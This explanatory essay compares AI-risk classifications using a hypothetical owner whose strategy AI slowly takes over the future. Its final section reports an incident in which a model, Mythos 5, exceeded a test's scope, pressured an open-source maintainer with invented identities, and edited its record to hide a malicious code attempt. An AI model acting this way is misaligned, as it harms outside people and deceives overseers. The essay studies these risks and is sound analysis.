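Some safety properties can also reduce one of these risks while increasing the other. Researchers often want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it after deployment. But someone who steals or seizes a corrigible system can use the same property to turn it towards their own aims. A system that firmly protects its existing goals would be harder to redirect in this way, but also harder to fix if those goals were bad.

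The argument is plausible, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that it is partly speculative and covers only a few techniques. It also doesn't show that alignment research does more harm than good. Suppose that such research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 15%. These figures are invented, and with different ones the total could rise, so whether alignment research reduces the total risk depends on the size of each effect.

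Aligning AI with everyone would seem to help with Bob too, because a system that gave weight to future people wouldn't sacrifice them for his profits. But Bob might not buy such a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies have an incentive to align AI with their users, who pay more for systems that serve them. A vendor whose product sometimes put future people first could lose customers to a competitor whose product never did.

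They therefore put more hope in social measures that could reduce both risks, such as independent assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and less intense races between companies or countries. Publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by contrast, helps outside safety researchers and may prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but it also makes it possible for more people to misuse the model. Slowing a race has no such obvious drawback for safety, and in Bob's case it would make it easier for an owner with doubts to refuse the AI without losing the business.

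## What the argument means for sorting AI risks into categories

Grace questioned three labels, but researchers have devised several other ways to sort AI risks by cause. Bob's case is a hard test for them because it has so many causes: an AI with its own aims, a buyer who suspects the danger, lawmakers who left the decision to him, and rivals who will buy the product if he doesn't.

### The incentives behind the last decision

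Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed their structural perspective in February 2019, almost two years before Grace's post. They complained that "misuse" and "accident" both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or a system behaves in an unintended way. People then think of remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the culprits.

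Those remedies assume that changing one person's behaviour would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think it would hardly matter in many situations. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the slide.

The comparison applies to Bob if he is one of a thousand owners, but not if he alone decides for the whole world. So whether incentives are the main cause depends on how many other people are buying.

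Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had disabled that brake. They were worried about competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Hiring better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained.

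The crash differs somewhat from an avalanche, however, because the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on. The incentives explain why they switched it off, and why engineers elsewhere might do the same, but their decision still mattered.

People who adopted the idea began to speak of "structural risk" as a third category beside misuse and accident. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that structure is a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, although one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. Some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence. For example, capable, well-meaning companies might hand over control to AI because they can't stay competitive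 otherwise. Bob and his rivals are in a similar position.

Clarke later found even this more complicated than necessary. Things go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, Clarke wrote in a comment, and often through "a complicated mixture of all three". One could still call a case structural if it is *mostly* about incentives, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" means.

Bob shows no malice or incompetence, the lawmakers are slightly incompetent, and incentives explain most of the outcome. But all three of Clarke's causes concern people. Two worlds with the same owners, lawmakers and competition could end very differently if the AI systems in only one of them shared their owners' values.

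### Whether intention is the right dividing line

David Krueger treats structure more like a category. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI (roughly, human extinction or something as bad) is structural, "like climate change". He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, though they advise against talking about proportions. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without accounting for harm to others, which he considers normal for any unregulated technology with large externalities. Neither Krueger nor anyone who replied to him names Grace, though one commenter recommends an earlier post on the topic without giving its title.

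Much of the discussion was about blame. Krueger thinks calling something an "accident" excuses the people responsible. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people often do blame the maker when a product fails in what they call an accident, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded that the point was good, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

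Both worries apply to Bob. If people call the loss of the future "structural", a thousand owners who suspected it was coming can each blame the system. If people call it an accident, they may conclude that the owners needed better training, which wouldn't have changed anything.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended a simpler distinction, based on whether the people who turned on an AI that kills everyone wanted that to happen. Byrnes finds that newcomers assume they must have wanted it, however often he tells them otherwise. Rob Bensinger draws a similar line, based on what the developers intended, but if somebody tries to use an AI to become a dictator and fails to align it, he counts the result as an accident. He reasons that it doesn't matter what people wanted to do with an AI if they can't get it to do that.

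Under either test, Bob's case is an accident, since nobody who built or bought the systems was trying to give them the universe. Calling it an accident helps correct the belief that every disaster must be intended by someone. But it also puts Bob in the same category as an owner who has never heard of AI takeover. Krueger raised this difficulty with Bensinger, asking whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. If predictable results count as intended, Bob's case may not be an accident, because his loss is a foreseen side effect.

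Byrnes also found a case that neither word covers, in which two countries use AI to fight a war, each system does what its generals want, and the fighting kills everyone. He wouldn't call this an accident, because the systems behaved as intended, and wouldn't necessarily call it misuse either. He therefore agreed with Krueger that the two words don't divide up existential risk properly. Neither word covers Bob's case either if his AI is aligned with him, as Andrew Critch takes it to be.

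### One indifferent creator or many

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to leave no gaps. Critch wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and they sort every harm that AI causes at the scale of a whole society by asking up to five questions in order:

| Question | Label if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
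| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Are they primarily acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the label is "state weaponization". The method comes from safety engineering, where engineers draw similar trees to check that they have covered every possible failure. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a complete scheme can still be useless. For example, sorting all disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would teach us nothing.

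Critch and Russell's category "willful indifference" covers AI creators who allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. Bob seems to fit this description, except that he bought his AI rather than creating it. Suppose one company made all the strategy systems. The harm would count as willful indifference if the company foresaw the takeover and sold them anyway, but as "worse than expected" if it had no idea, even if every customer suspected the truth.

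If many separate companies made the systems, the category is "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell's real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The Production Web also falls into this category.

The scheme is easy to adapt by asking about adopters instead of creators. Bob then counts as willfully indifferent if he decides alone and expects a substantial risk, while a thousand independent owners count as a case of diffused responsibility. But the first question is whether the adopters are unified, and if they aren't, what they expected or wanted doesn't affect the label. A thousand owners who care nothing for the future therefore get the same label as a thousand who would all have voted for a ban. The difference matters in practice, because owners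 who want a ban will probably welcome a regulator, and owners who don't care will probably lobby against one.

Critch and Russell also propose different remedies for the two types. For diffuse harms, they want institutions that can see how many companies' systems interact, because no single company may be able to notice the problem. For willful indifference, they emphasise outside scrutiny, because a profitable company seldom changes course by itself. In their story, a company's testing software learns to gain users by causing them to create problems for each other. Some employees object, and one arranges an external audit, but the software is so opaque that the auditors find no fault.

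Bob's world would probably need both remedies. Owners could use a working audit to learn what the strategy systems were really aiming for, but a worried owner who acted alone would still lose business.

### Harm that comes from people and AI together

The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines many other people's classifications. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they built it. In the version of March 2026, they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and 1,480 of those risks came with enough detail to sort by cause. Each risk gets one answer to each of three questions:

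| Question | Answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | AI 42%, humans 38% | 21% |
| Was it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35% | About 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

Bob's case happens after deployment, and its cause falls under "other", which includes risks that arise from people and AI interacting "rather than either agent alone". This is close to Grace's claim that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together.

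The 21% also includes risks whose original descriptions were vague about who or what was responsible, so it doesn't show that a fifth of AI risks are like Bob's. Slattery and colleagues say that existing frameworks rarely discussed interaction explicitly. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public page, describes "other" as "some other reason or ambiguous" without mentioning interaction. Somebody who relied on that page might well put Bob's case under "human", since he made the purchase.

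Intention is harder to classify. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. This is looser than Grace's test of whether somebody wanted the outcome, because it also counts foreseen side effects. Bob's case is therefore intentional if he is confident that AI will take over, but less clear if he only suspects it. The lawmakers didn't expect the outcome at all, though the AI systems may have expected it from the start. When the cause is classified as "other", the definition doesn't specify whose expectations count.

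Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or AI simplifies reality, and that they haven't tested whether independent users would reliably sort new risks in the same way. Bob's case suggests that users might not. The percentages measure how often existing frameworks describe each kind of risk, not how likely or severe the risks are.

Bob's case fits more easily into a second classification in the repository, by type of harm, because a risk can belong to several types at once. His case could go under competitive dynamics, loss of human agency, and AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. But a reader who finds it under all three still doesn't know how the causes are related.

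### Aligned with whom

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes one of Grace's labels, misalignment, and divides it into parts. The starting point is an idea from economics. A *principal* (such as a company's owner) hands a task to an *agent* (such as a manager), who may not do what the principal would like. LaCroix puts people in the role of principal and AI in the role of agent, and finds three ways for things to go wrong:

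- *Objectives:* the goal that developers give the system is a poor stand-in for what people really want from it.
- *Information:* people can't see or check well enough what the system is doing.
- *Principals:* different people want different things, and the system serves some at the expense of others.

Solving one of these problems doesn't necessarily solve the others. The AI that found the factory owner a cheap waste site may have had the goal the owner wanted, and the owner could have checked every step. Its only failure is in the "principals" category, because the villagers wanted something else. LaCroix therefore holds that a system can be well aligned relative to one person and misaligned relative to another.

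All three problems could be present in Bob's case. The AI pursues businesses that succeed in name only, a poor stand-in for the thriving business Bob had in mind. He suspects where this is heading but probably can't inspect the system closely enough to be sure. And he gains while people in the future lose. LaCroix calls the people who create, deploy, use or profit from a system its "shareholders" and the people it affects its "stakeholders". He expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are distinct. They are clearly distinct in this case, because Bob's victims haven't been born yet.

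LaCroix's scheme therefore describes more of Bob's case than the others do, but it differs from Grace's account on whether the AI has values of its own. Grace treats the AI as a new party that has its own values and benefits from the bargain. LaCroix writes that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only objectives that people programmed, usually incompletely. On that view, Bob harmed other people by delegating a task badly, not by striking a bargain with anyone.

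None of the three headings covers competition between buyers, either. We can use them to describe what is wrong with each of a thousand purchases, but not to explain why a thousand owners who would prefer a ban all buy anyway. LaCroix proposes that institutions manage misalignment continuously and let the affected communities contest decisions. That would help the villagers more than it would help future generations.

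### Which label fits a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had to find their way through a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of them instead acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

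AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure everything they could do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs.

Neither organisation was testing Grace's categories, so applying them here is a matter of interpretation. The attack also failed, so the labels have to describe an attempt rather than a disaster.

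"Misuse" fits this case badly, because AISI's staff wanted a measurement and nobody told the model to deceive anyone. AISI accepts that its staff's choices partly enabled the attack, but this doesn't mean they wanted it.

"Accident" fits much better, because nobody in charge wanted the attack and several things had gone wrong. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". But staff errors don't explain everything, since the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had all the instructions it needed.

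"Misalignment" fits too, because the model steered events towards the attack and its makers didn't want that. In October, AISI (2026) investigated how failures of alignment had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. This makes it hard to argue that the model simply mistook the real world for part of the exercise. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic itself concluded that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty.

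It is less clear that the model wanted to do harm. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its task, and the maintainer was a means to that end. One of Grace's commenters proposed defining an accident as any outcome whose bad part was irrelevant to the AI. Under that definition, AISI's explanation would favour "accident" over "misalignment".

If the incident must have one label, "misalignment" is probably the best. AISI says its settings were common practice in testing advanced models, so they alone don't explain why this exercise went so differently from earlier ones. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, which suggests the problem isn't limited to Mythos 5.

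AISI's position also differed from Bob's. Like Bob, it accepted some risk for a benefit, but it didn't anticipate behaviour this severe, and it could have prevented the attack by changing its own settings. It has since worked on stronger containment and monitoring as well as on alignment, and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
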